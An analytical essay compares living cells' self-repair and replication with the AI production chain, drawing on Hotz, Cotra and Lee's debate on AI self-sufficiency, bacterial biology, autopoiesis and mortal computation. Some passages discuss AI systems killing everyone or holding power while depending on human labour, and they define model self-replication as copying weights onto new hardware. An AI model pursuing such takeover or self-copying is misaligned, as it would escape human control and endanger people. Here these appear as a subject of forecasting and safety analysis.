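# Can industrial computers and robots sustain a general intelligence, as living cells do?

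## What the question is and the terms it needs

A living cell takes in simple chemicals and uses them to repair itself, grow and build another cell like itself. Computers and robots don't do this. Miners dig the ores, refineries purify them, fabs (factories that make computer chips) etch circuits into silicon, power stations supply the current, and technicians replace whatever wears out. Together these steps, from the mine to the data centre, make up the artificial intelligence (AI) production chain, which depends on human work. People disagree about what that dependence means for AI. Can such hardware sustain a general intelligence, one that handles roughly the full range of mental tasks that people handle? Could machines ever keep themselves going without people?

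In June 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai argued that there are two "stacks" of life, one biological and one silicon, each built up in layers. The biological stack starts with reproduction. The earliest RNA-like organisms could already copy themselves, and everything since depends on that ability. The silicon stack is nowhere near able to copy itself, and nobody has built a machine that could survive in nature as a bird does. Hotz concluded that if an AI catastrophe brought civilisation down, the AIs would "probably die out" too.

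Lex Fridman, the interviewer, suggested several ways around this. He mentioned the mobile robots he works with, and Hotz asked whether they had microchips and, since they did, whether they also included a fab. Fridman suggested that the robots could visit a factory or a repair shop. Hotz answered that this gives up robustness, because living things reproduce without repair shops and would go on doing so if civilisation vanished. A 3D printer that prints more printers would also have to print chips, and Hotz asked how it would dope the silicon (add traces of other elements to control how it conducts) and etch it. A robot that carried a fab, along with all the machines that make the machines in the fab, would be enormous. Hotz thought that reproducing it would take most of society, and he asked whether people could reproduce their own civilisation on Mars.

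Hotz's inference rests on the fact that no machine today can reproduce in this sense, and on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive long before robustness. Without the forecast, the conclusion fails, because an AI that lost its human helpers after robots had taken over the mines and fabs would not be stranded. Hotz supported the forecast mainly by pointing to how far machines are from robustness. He did not argue that silicon could never achieve it. He called a robot that builds itself "very, very hard", and said that silicon technology changes much faster than biology does.

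Hotz's test is also stricter than survival requires. A single robot does not need a fab inside it if a population of machines can run the fabs together. His point about robustness still has some force, because a population that relies on a few large factories can lose them.

The worry is much older than electronics. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* traces speculation about self-reproducing machines back to the seventeenth century, and the English author Samuel Butler came close to Hotz's conclusion in 1863. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he thought that machines without mankind would fare as badly as the British would if every other animal in Britain died and all foreign trade were cut off, or worse. He wavered on whether machines would always depend on people. He wrote that their reproduction "will remain always in our hands", and then,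 a little further on, that they might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional author answers the objection that only people make machines reproduce by pointing out that red clover needs a bumblebee to carry its pollen, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, take this and a companion analogy from the division of labour in ant colonies as an argument that machines reproducing collectively are no less lifelike than a single machine that copies itself. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed, on paper, a machine that could build any machine described on its instruction tape, including itself. A 1980 NASA summer study, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, applied the idea to a factory on the Moon.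 In the present debate, it is applied to AI and the industry behind it.

### Three claims that run together

Someone who objects that AI cannot look after itself may mean one of three things, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

One possible meaning is that hardware which cannot maintain itself cannot carry general intelligence. This is a claim about minds and their substrate, the physical stuff an intelligence runs on, such as neurons or silicon chips. The relevant evidence is about thinking, not about the number of fabs and mines. It concerns whether a body's work of keeping itself alive contributes something to intelligence that a computer serviced by technicians must lack, and how far AI systems have got on chips that do not rebuild themselves. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thought it unproductive to argue over whether artificial general intelligence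 (AGI) already exists. She wrote that people have certainly built artefacts that are fairly general and fairly intelligent, but she did not think that the leading model of the day met the usual definitions of AGI. The cognitive gaps she listed in the AI agents of January 2026 included learning on the job and flexible long-term memory. A defender of the claim has to show that self-maintaining hardware would close these gaps, or that another gap will remain that only such hardware can close. Hotz's view does not support the claim, since he expects superintelligence to come long before robustness.

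A much stronger claim is that machine intelligence can never sustain itself without people. "Never" covers all possible machines, so no number of present failures can establish the claim, and a single working example would refute it. Defending it would require an obstacle in principle, or an industrial step that no machine could ever perform. The relevant evidence is the theory of self-copying machines, engineering studies of how much of itself a factory could make, and the living cell, which proves that matter can be arranged to sustain and copy itself, though not that steel and silicon can. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, a chapter on the history of the idea, concludes that a machine that collects its own raw materials and builds its own offspring faces major engineering challenges but no obvious barrier in theory, which is weaker than a demonstration that it can be built. Some informed people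 still consider "never" possible. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk* between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee gives it a 10 or 20 percent chance, though he adds that enough smart AI would probably find some way, perhaps with a technology quite unlike today's manufacturing.

Cotra and Lee agree on the modest claim that machine intelligence cannot sustain itself yet. The relevant evidence would be an inventory of the production chain, showing which jobs people still do, which jobs machines do, and which of the human jobs would stop everything if nobody did them. No such inventory came up in their exchange, and Cotra said she was "craving" a detailed one. She guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee did not object. They disagree about how long this dependence will last. Cotra thinks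 it will more likely than not be under ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty.

If general intelligence required self-maintenance, today's computers and robots could not have it, because they cannot maintain themselves, but a later machine that could might have it. Self-maintenance does not require general intelligence, since bacteria maintain themselves without it. A machine could also be highly intelligent and still be unable to keep itself running once the power station stopped, which is the case Hotz described.

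### Self-sufficient AI

To argue about "not yet", we need to know what would count as self-sufficient. Cotra, who works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines an AI population as self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died. The population includes the AI systems and the physical infrastructure that supports them: the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that can build and maintain that industry.

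The test applies to a population together with its industry, so no robot has to contain a chip factory. The population has to grow as well as keep running. The word "indefinitely" also rules out relying on stockpiles. A warehouse of spare chips might keep a data centre running for a long time after the last technician died, but the stock would run down without the machines replacing it. Cotra does allow growth to stop at hard physical limits.

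Cotra's definition depends on what people have built and deployed, as well as on what AI can do. Coinlive reported that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had earlier defined AGI as AI powerful enough to carry on civilisation by itself if all humans disappeared and it received robot bodies. His test concerns what the AI could do once it had those bodies, whereas Cotra's does not assume it would be given any. She imagines an AI that could run every stage of its own production if put in charge, in a world where people have kept the building and maintenance of power plants for themselves. If those people all died, the AI might be unable to build robots fast enough to save the grid it runs on, although it might find some creative way out. That world would come much closer to passing Buterin's test than Cotra's.

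Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage for forecasting. She expects AI companies, fabs and fab equipment makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Anyone who finds this implausible disagrees with her about the economy, but may still agree with her about what AI will be able to do. Lee partly fits this description. He would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he expects the machines to take much longer.

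The milestone's boundaries are unclear. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, pointed out how hard it is to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy, since every machine in the chain has suppliers of its own. Cotra also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still help, and nobody can tell whether those people are replaceable. In the debate, she called self-sufficiency a fairly late milestone and proposed weaker ones that she thinks will bear more directly on policy, such as how many people a given AI population needs and whether they need expert skills or could simply follow the AI's instructions.

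Cotra wants the concept because she fears that AI systems might kill everyone. Systems that did so before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. This dependence is less reassuring than it seems because, as Cotra notes, AI systems could plausibly hold power over the world while still relying on people for physical work.

### The basic terms

Self-repair means restoring one's own damaged or worn parts without outside help. A cut finger heals, but a chip with a burnt-out circuit generally doesn't repair itself. A data centre in which robots replaced dead chips would repair itself as a whole even though no individual chip did, so it matters whether a writer means the chip or the whole data centre.

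A system self-replicates when it makes a complete working copy of itself that can make further copies. NASA's proposal for a lunar factory, in *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), also requires that the copies be able to replicate. Writers on AI safety also use the word more narrowly. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an AI model replicates when it copies its code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) onto new hardware. This can spread a program across existing chips, but it doesn't make new ones. Cotra expects an AI population left alone to grow at first through software, for instance by training smaller models so that more copies fit on the same machines. Those gains would eventually run out, and the population would then have to mine, manufacture and build to keep growing.

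Adaptation is change that keeps a system working when its surroundings or supplies change. Living populations adapt through inherited variation and natural selection, and machines could also adapt through deliberate redesign. According to Cotra, a self-sufficient AI population would have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran short, and would probably have to cope with heat or pollution from its own industry.

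Closure is the degree to which a system can supply the materials, parts, energy and information needed to copy itself. By the standard in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a factory has 100 percent closure only if it makes all its own components and all the tools needed to make them. This definition makes Hotz's question about the fab more exact. A robot factory that makes its own frames and motors but imports its chips falls short of full closure, and it stops copying itself when the imports stop.

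A seed is the smallest set of machines that could grow into a self-replicating industry. Freitas (1981) described a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton seed.

Even with full closure, a system would still depend on its surroundings. Every organism takes in energy and matter, gives off heat and waste, and dies if sealed off. Cotra describes maintaining an AI population as a continuous battle against entropy, the tendency of ordered things to run down, and this maintenance would use energy continuously. Machines would need sunlight or fuel, ores, high-purity quartz for silicon, and somewhere to shed their heat. "Self-sufficient" here means that the machines do the work of turning these supplies into more machines, not that they are isolated.

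So a claim of self-replication means little until one knows what the surroundings provide. A robot that snaps ready-made modules together into a second robot has copied itself in a sense, but other people's factories did most of the manufacturing. *Self-Reproducing Machines* sets a far stricter standard, under which a completely self-reproducing machine collects and processes its own raw materials. Butler's clover raises the same problem of where the reproducing system ends and its surroundings begin. Clover needs bumblebees to reproduce, and people and machines have likewise been making more machines together since before Butler wrote. Cotra's definition removes the people but leaves everything else in place, so the machines could use plants or bacteria if these helped.

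## How living things repair, copy and adapt themselves

In his comparison, Hotz assumes that living things look after themselves. The human gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about the best evidence for this view. In a laboratory flask, it can live on glucose (a simple sugar), oxygen and a few dissolved salts. It builds a second *E. coli* from these without any other organism doing any of the assembly.

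### One bacterium through a division

Proteins in the cell's membrane bring in glucose, along with ammonium, phosphate and other salts. The cell breaks down some of the glucose and uses the energy to make ATP, a small molecule that powers most of its reactions. It uses the rest to build new parts. Martin (2026) points out in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* that the two uses have to balance. A cell that burned all its glucose would have no carbon to build with, and one that burned none would run out of ATP at once.

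Biologists disagree about how many billions of ATP molecules a cell needs to divide once. Martin, using figures from the 1970s, estimates that the building work takes 5.8 billion, and laboratory measurements of growth imply a total supply of about 10 billion. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch's method gives roughly 40 billion. Martin rejects this because the cell would have to get about 120 ATP from each glucose molecule, and burning glucose with oxygen yields only about 30. Martin is a party to this heated dispute, but the measured supply is a serious problem for Lynch's figure.

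Meanwhile the cell copies its DNA. The chromosome of the standard laboratory strain of E. coli is a loop of 4,639,675 base pairs, and two sets of copying enzymes start at one point and travel round it in opposite directions. Copying takes 42 minutes in cells that divide every 24 minutes, according to BioNumbers' *Time to replicate the chromosome in exponentially growing E. coli Br*, an entry in a Harvard database of biological measurements. The cells can divide this quickly because they start new rounds of copying before the current one is finished, so a newborn cell already contains partly copied DNA for its own daughters.

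*The Rate and Spectrum of Spontaneous Mutations in Mycobacterium smegmatis* describes three safeguards that limit copying errors. The copying enzyme usually adds the base that pairs correctly with the old strand. If it adds a wrong one, a proofreading component cuts it out. Other proteins then find and correct mismatches that proofreading missed. In *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli*, Jago, Green and colleagues (2026) pooled 32 experiments and found that strains without mismatch repair mutated about 120 times as fast as normal ones, and strains without proofreading about 4,000 times as fast.

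Lee, Popodi and colleagues (2012), in *Rate and molecular spectrum of spontaneous mutations in the bacterium Escherichia coli*, found that the bacterium, with its error correction intact, makes about one mutation per thousand copies of its genome, or 2.2 errors per ten billion bases copied. A textbook section, W. W. Norton's *The Maintenance of DNA Sequences*, gives about three per ten billion for bacteria and roughly one per ten billion for human cells.

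The cell uses about 70 percent of its energy to make protein, according to *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*. The machines that make protein, called ribosomes, move along an RNA copy of a gene and join amino acids in the order the gene specifies. A growing *E. coli* cell has 20,000 to 27,000 ribosomes, according to *The selfish ribosome*, and they make all the cell's proteins, including those that go into new ribosomes.

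This limits how fast a cell can grow, and *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* calculates the limit. The 55 proteins of a ribosome contain about 7,400 amino acids, and a ribosome adds about 21 a second, so it needs about six minutes to make the protein for another ribosome. Real cells are much slower because their ribosomes also have to make every other protein. *E. coli* doubles in about 20 minutes in nutrient broth. *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth* (Belliveau, Chure and colleagues, 2021) compared the main jobs that a cell must finish before it divides and found that protein synthesis sets the pace.

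At the end, a ring of protein forms around the middle of the lengthened cell and tightens until it pinches the cell in two. Each daughter cell gets a chromosome and roughly half of the ribosomes, enzymes and membrane, without which the chromosome could do nothing.

### Why a cell can make all its own parts

A cell uses few kinds of material. Carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur make up most of its dry weight, and it also contains small amounts of metals such as magnesium and iron. *E. coli* turns these elements into a few dozen kinds of building block: 20 amino acids for its proteins, four bases each for DNA and RNA, and a modest range of sugars and fats. Cells make thousands of different proteins by joining the same 20 amino acids in different orders. To make a new kind of protein, a cell therefore needs a new sequence, but usually no new material or tool.

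The ribosome can make almost any protein, including the enzymes that break down sugar, build fats and copy DNA, and proteins do nearly all the other work in the cell. So a single type of assembler makes the whole cell, including more ribosomes, either directly or through the enzymes it produces. Most of the parts also need no machine to put them in position. Proteins fold by themselves or with help from other proteins, and the pieces of a ribosome largely stick together in the right arrangement as they collide in water.

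The cell stores the description of all these parts in its DNA. It uses the DNA as instructions when it makes proteins, and copies the DNA without interpreting it when it divides. Von Neumann gave his machine's instruction tape the same two uses before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

*Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (Shirt-Ediss, 2016) argues that a cell is more than a set of instructions in a bag, because it works only when its membrane, metabolism and genetic template are closely coupled. The membrane controls what enters and leaves, the metabolism supplies energy and makes new membrane, and the template specifies the enzymes for both. Shirt-Ediss doubts that the three could have developed separately and joined late to form a working cell. His subject is the origin of life, but if he is right, copying a whole system will be harder than a list of the parts it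 can make would suggest.

### The smallest cell that copies itself

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute have tried to find out how few genes a cell needs to copy itself. They began with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with an already small genome, and made a synthetic version of that genome with 901 genes. They then disrupted its genes to find out which ones the cell could lose, and in 2016 they produced JCVI-syn3.0, which has 438 genes for proteins and 35 for RNA. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides, encodes an assortment*, describe it as still the smallest bacterium that can survive in a rich broth free of other cells. It doubles in about three hours, compared with one hour for its natural ancestor.

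A close relative, JCVI-syn3A, has a few genes restored and grows faster. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* sorts its 452 protein genes by what they do. The largest group, 212 genes, handles genetic information by copying DNA and making RNA and protein. Another 143 serve metabolism and transport, and six serve processes such as cell division. The remaining 91 had no clear function.

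The number of genes with unknown functions has been shrinking. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that when the Venter researchers published syn3.0, 149 of its genes had no specific known function. Mushegian and colleagues put the share of proteins with still unknown functions at about 15 percent, and they predicted functions for about a quarter of those. Earlier work had suggested that some of the unexplained genes neutralise toxic by-products of metabolism or clear away damaged proteins and RNA. If so, even a cell with this few genes needs some of them for maintenance.

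Syn3.0's low gene count depends on the broth it grows in. Mycoplasmas have lost the ability to make many of their own building blocks, and *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells* notes that they take up complex nutrients from their surroundings instead. For example, they need ready-made fatty acids and cholesterol. *E. coli* can make all its amino acids and bases from glucose and salts, but it has more than 4,000 genes. In the terms used for factories, syn3.0 is a smaller replicator than *E. coli* and has lower closure. Syn3.0 also needed an existing cell to start. The researchers assembled its genome from short pieces of synthetic DNA and put it into a living mycoplasma cell, whose machinery began expressing the new genes.

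### Repair, and where it stops

Radiation, certain chemicals and reactive forms of oxygen from the cell's own metabolism damage DNA, between copyings as well as during them. In many cases enzymes cut the damaged stretch out of one strand and rebuild it to match the other strand, which serves as a backup copy. *Stability across the Whole Nuclear Genome*, a review of yeast, plant, worm and chicken cells, estimates that mismatch repair alone corrects at least 98 percent of copying errors.

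This kind of accuracy may limit how complex an organism can be. By W. W. Norton's estimate, a species can rely on perhaps 30,000 essential genes at the observed mutation rate. With more, damage to at least one would become too likely. If the mutation rate were ten times higher, the limit would be about 3,000, and evolution would have stopped at organisms much simpler than the fruit fly.

Animals also replace whole cells. The lining of the human gut renews itself within about a week, and a red blood cell lasts about four months. Stem cells, which keep dividing after other cells have specialised, supply the replacements. When skin is cut, clotting blood seals the gap, immune cells clear away microbes and debris, and neighbouring cells divide and move in. The body does this without outside help, but the result is often imperfect. Deep wounds leave scars, and people can't regrow a lost arm, although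 a salamander can regrow a leg.

None of this keeps an individual alive forever. Damage builds up with age and the supply of fresh cells becomes less reliable, though biologists still argue over what drives ageing. Replacing cells also carries a risk, because every division can introduce new mutations, and cancer results largely from mutations that have accumulated in the body's cells. The line of descent outlasts individual bodies because egg and sperm cells carry the DNA into new ones. Humans would therefore pass a test like Cotra's as a population, but not as individuals.

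The brain, the one organ known to support general intelligence, is poor at replacing its cells. Most neurons in the human cerebral cortex form before birth and have to last a lifetime. Researchers dispute whether adults grow a useful number of new neurons anywhere in the brain. Neurons keep renewing their own proteins and membranes, but when a cortical neuron dies, the brain generally does not replace it. The surviving neurons can sometimes take over part of its work.

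The human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the body's power at rest, though it makes up only about two percent of the body's weight. It stores hardly any energy or oxygen, so if its blood supply stops, a person loses consciousness within seconds and lasting damage begins within minutes. The brain depends on the rest of the body for energy and oxygen, as a processor depends on an outside supply of electricity, so the system that maintains itself is the whole body.

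### Adaptation by mutation and selection

Organisms deal with many changes without altering their genes. *E. coli* switches on its genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. A bacterial population depends largely on mutation and selection to cope with changes that its existing genes can't handle.

Most mutations have no effect or are harmful. *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators* describes them as a constant threat to genetic information, but adaptive evolution requires them. It also reports that artificial evolution has produced bacteria with mutation rates about ten times lower than natural ones, so the natural rate is apparently not the lowest that chemistry allows. It is not known whether bacteria benefit in the long run from making some errors. One hypothesis is that they do not, and that selection lowers the rate until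 the benefit of lowering it further is too small for selection to act on.

Bacteria make up for the rarity of useful mutations by reproducing in large numbers. A single *E. coli* cell can have several billion descendants in less than a day. At one mutation per thousand genome copies, those descendants together carry several million new mutations, about as many as there are positions in the genome. A good share of all possible one-letter changes therefore occurs within a day, and a cell with a change that speeds its growth leaves more offspring.

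In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 cultures of *E. coli* to watch them adapt. They have since passed 70,000 generations, according to the Davidson Institute, an Israeli science-education organisation. Each day his laboratory moves one percent of each culture into fresh medium with a little glucose, and the bacteria go through six or seven generations before the next transfer. After 50,000 generations the evolved bacteria grew about 70 percent faster than their ancestor when the two competed in the same flask. Most of that gain came early. After more than 30,000 generations, one culture also became able to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally cannot do. Citrate had been in the medium from the beginning.

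Genomes from the experiment show how slowly mutations, the raw material of adaptation, arise in any one line of descent. *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* used 19 genomes from the first 40,000 generations and counted only mutations that leave proteins unchanged, so that selection would hardly affect the result. It estimated 0.89 errors per ten billion bases, somewhat below Lee and colleagues' figure. At that rate, a lineage picks up one point mutation about every 2,400 generations.

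Adapting this way takes a great many generations and deaths. Lenski's laboratory discards 99 percent of the bacteria every day, most of them no worse than those it keeps. In nature, starvation and predators remove bacteria instead. Martin calculates that *E. coli* dividing three times an hour would outweigh the Earth in less than 48 hours. This doesn't happen, so nearly all of a cell's potential descendants must die or never exist.

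Selection also cannot act on future benefits, so it has difficulty producing a change that helps only after several useless steps. Martin remarks that nobody has reported *E. coli* turning into yeast in 75,000 generations of observation. Evolution is slower still in people. Each child is born with about 70 new mutations, but a generation takes 25 to 30 years, so the 70,000 generations of Lenski's experiment would take around two million years. People mostly adapt by learning and making things, which takes far less time.

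### How self-sufficient organisms are

*E. coli* looks independent in a flask partly because people supply its glucose, which comes from plants. The oxygen it uses comes from photosynthesis. *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs* describes a cycle of feast and famine outside the laboratory, in which gut bacteria live on their host's meals and run short of food once they reach the sewer. Soil bacteria around plant roots feed on what the roots release. Cyanobacteria are closer to independent, since they make their own sugars from light, water and carbon dioxide, and some take nitrogen from the air.

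Animals depend on other organisms more than *E. coli* does. The human body cannot make nine of the 20 amino acids or most vitamins, and has to get them from food. The mitochondria that produce most of the ATP in human cells descend from a bacterium that merged with another cell. Viruses are the most dependent, because they have no ribosomes and can reproduce only by using a cell's machinery.

Computers are more like viruses than bacteria. They help to run the fabs where people make them, but they cannot reproduce on their own. Living things already vary in how much they depend on others to reproduce, and computers fall at the dependent end of that range, so dependence alone does not separate machines from life. But computers depend on different things. *E. coli* needs energy and simple chemicals, which it can get from many sources, and does all the assembly itself, whereas a data centre needs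 particular finished parts and people who know how to make and fit them.

The human population, at its present size, depends on industry too. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser, mostly with natural gas, and by the usual estimates it feeds roughly half of the world's people. Cities also need pumped water, refrigeration and transport. Hotz's remark that living things would go on reproducing if civilisation vanished is true of humanity as a species, but a large share of the people now alive would die. The survivors could live by farming and foraging, as people did for thousands of years before factories, and raise children who did the same, whereas today's machines have no way to sustain and reproduce themselves without industry.

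## Whether general intelligence needs a body that maintains itself

Some biologists and philosophers think that machines that cannot maintain themselves are limited in how intelligent they can become. The strongest argument for this view is that a general intelligence must have goals of its own in order to decide what is worth doing and notice which things around it could help. Only something with needs has goals of its own, and needs come from having to keep oneself in existence, as every living thing must. A computer that technicians power and repair has no such needs, so by this argument it can pursue the goals people give it but cannot be generally intelligent.

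### Systems that produce themselves

The link between needs and self-maintenance owes much to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), they proposed that what all living things have in common is autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes components, and those components keep the network going and form the boundary between it and its surroundings. A cell fits this definition, but a car or a data centre does not, because its parts come from factories and not from the processes that go on inside it.

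Maturana went further and wrote that "living as a process is a process of cognition". He defined a cognitive system as one that can act in ways relevant to its own maintenance. By this definition, a bacterium swimming towards sugar has cognition even without a nervous system, while a chess program that beats every human player lacks cognition. But this follows from his definition, so it gives no reason to expect the program to fail at any task.

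Maturana and Varela wrote that a machine's organisation does not depend on what its components are made of, and that any physical system that is autopoietic is alive. Their theory excludes today's computers but not every system made of silicon. A population of robots that made all its own parts and its own boundary might qualify as autopoietic.

Later researchers in the same tradition doubted that self-production always brings cognition. *The embodied transcendental* (Khachouf, Poletti and Pagnoni, 2013) describes two counterexamples. Bourgine and Stewart modeled a tiny bubble mathematically. A chemical seeps in through its membrane and reacts to form a component that plugs holes as the membrane decays. The bubble lasts as long as repair keeps pace with decay, but it never acts on its surroundings, so Bourgine and Stewart denied that it has cognition. Bitbol and Luisi considered a droplet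 enclosed by fatty molecules. It absorbs a precursor of those molecules, turns it into more membrane, grows and eventually divides, but it has no metabolism to select useful substances and expel waste. The philosopher Evan Thompson suggested that the dispute may be about words, since a stricter definition of autopoiesis would exclude both examples.

For AI, it matters more whether a system can have cognition without producing itself. Bourgine (2010) holds that it can, and calls a system cognitive if its senses trigger actions that keep it viable. A robot that returned to its charger before its battery ran out would seem to meet this definition, even if a factory made all its parts.

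### Needs and new uses for things

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) uses these ideas to argue that ordinary computers cannot achieve AGI. The argument begins with affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for the opportunities and obstacles that a creature's surroundings present, such as a step it can climb or a locked door that keeps it out. Whether something is an affordance depends on the creature's goals and abilities.

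Roli and colleagues' main example is a car's engine block, which can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. They argue that nobody could list all its uses in advance or deduce one use from another. Knowing that the block holds down paper does not tell you that its corners can crack coconuts. They also argue that an algorithm works only by deduction from the categories its design gives it. In their view, it can combine those categories in a vast number of ways but cannot break them up to make new ones, so it never finds a truly new use.

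On this view, organisms can find new uses for objects because they have something at stake. An animal constantly rebuilds itself and regulates its boundary with the world, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Particular features of an object therefore matter to it. Because an algorithm wants nothing, it has no basis for picking out the relevant features.

Roli and colleagues deny that a robot body would help. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it has no way to determine that this matters for opening coconuts and that nudging the block to the left does not. If the solution takes several such discoveries, the robot cannot detect that it is getting closer, so it can succeed only by luck. If its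 programmers had built in the rule that hard, sharp things break shells, the robot would not have discovered anything.

The weakest step is the one from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". A program can produce answers without containing a list of them, and a system that learns from raw images or text can respond to combinations its designers never considered. Roli and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the algorithm and the training set-up still implicitly fix the system's categories, and that its designers choose the measure of success that training improves.

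Much the same is true of people, though. Evolution fixed our senses and the basic layout of our brains, and nobody chooses to feel hunger or pain. Someone who cracks a coconut on an engine block also draws on years of handling hard objects. If earlier experience means that the robot has discovered nothing, the same is true of the person.

Roli and colleagues conclude that organisms do things that no universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) could do. That would be a remarkable fact about physics, but they infer it from the open-ended range of uses that things can have, not from any particular process in a cell that a computer could not simulate. They draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no single formal model captures everything an organism can do. They accept that people can always extend a model to cover a newly observed behaviour,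 but say that the extensions would never end. It is unclear why a machine could not make the extensions itself.

They also consider the possibility that nobody could tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by observing it. They answer that their account explains more about organisms, including self-repair. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt the account, but it does not identify a task at which the algorithm must fail. Their conclusion also covers only AI that runs as algorithms, and they think it might not apply to robots built from living cells.

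The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio start from a similar concern but reach a more hopeful conclusion. AI researchers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. An organism's goals come from homeostasis, the process of keeping conditions in the body, such as temperature, within the limits that allow life. They propose building robots that similarly regulate their own condition, using recent work on soft, flexible materials. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that such a robot would sense threats to its existence and would have to develop feelings to guide how it protected itself. Man and Damasio expect these machines to work better across a range of environments, but they say only that the machines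 "might" acquire a source of motivation.

Man and Damasio also require much less than autopoiesis. A robot could protect its battery and its skin while a factory supplied both. If that is enough to give a robot goals of its own, general intelligence needs at most a body at risk, not one that can rebuild itself. A program could also track a simulated energy store and act to protect it. If this made the program as flexible as the robot, it would not need a physical body.

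The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness probably depends on being alive. This view concerns whether a machine could have experiences, but a machine without them might still do everything by which people judge general intelligence.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that something is a belief, a goal or a calculation because of what causes it and what it causes. The philosopher Hilary Putnam developed this view in the 1960s, partly by comparing minds with computers. A person, an abacus or a chip can add two and three, and functionalists think the same holds for thought in general. If neurons contribute to intelligence through how they process signals, then chips that processed signals in the same way would be just as intelligent, whether or not they repaired themselves.

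A functionalist can likewise say that a machine has a goal if something in it steers its behaviour towards a result as conditions change, whether evolution, a programmer or training put the goal there. Roli and colleagues would answer that an organism may die if it fails, while a program loses nothing. This difference is real, but someone still has to show that it affects what organisms and programs can do.

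Medicine gives some reason to separate thinking from self-maintenance. Patients can still think while ventilators, dialysis machines and intravenous feeding do much of the work of keeping them alive. But their cells continue to rebuild themselves, and their minds developed in bodies that had needs. A defender of the biological view can therefore argue that intelligence has to develop under those conditions, even if it can later do without some of them.

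Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, challenges the contrast between organisms and algorithms. It argues that life is computational because open-ended evolution requires a constructor like von Neumann's, and any such constructor is also a universal computer. If every organism computes, Roli and colleagues cannot simply treat organisms and algorithms as opposites. However, something that contains a computer may also do things that are not computation, so the argument does not refute their view that organisms do more than compute.

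Functionalism could fail in other ways, and even if it is true, it shows only that an intelligent machine is possible, not that one exists. It also does not settle how much of what the body does a machine would need to reproduce. Hunger, hormones and tiredness change how people think. If general intelligence depends on them, a machine would need counterparts, though these might exist only in software. The philosopher John Searle objected that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculator does give the right sum, and solving a problem is more like calculating in this respect.

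### Mortal and immortal computation

Even if the same computation can run on different hardware, it may use far more energy on some than on others. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, distinguished two kinds of computation on this basis. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his definitions. Ordinary software is "immortal" because people can preserve its knowledge by loading the same program or weights onto another machine. In "mortal" computation, the learned values are useful only on the hardware that learned them, so the computation "dies with the hardware".

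Brains compute in the mortal way, because what a person has learned depends on connections between particular neurons and can't be loaded into another brain. Engineers make digital chips immortal by using enough power for every transistor to register a clear 0 or 1, so that two chips running the same program give the same result. An analogue chip can compute with continuous voltages instead. The current through a component equals the voltage multiplied by the component's conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying and adding, so this could save a great deal of energy. But no two analogue chips are quite alike, so each would have to learn settings that suit its own imperfections, and those settings might not work on another chip.

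Much of the energy in an ordinary computer goes on moving data. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, put the cost of moving data between a processor and separate memory chips at nearly 100 times the cost of the arithmetic done on it. A brain avoids most of this because the connections that store what it has learned also process its signals. Ororbia and Friston also appeal to Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

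E = k_B T ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It is the same for mortal and immortal machines, so the advantage of mortal hardware has to come from how it computes, above all from keeping memory and processing together. Engineers can also combine memory and processing in chips that still accept copied weights, which would save some of the energy without making the hardware mortal.

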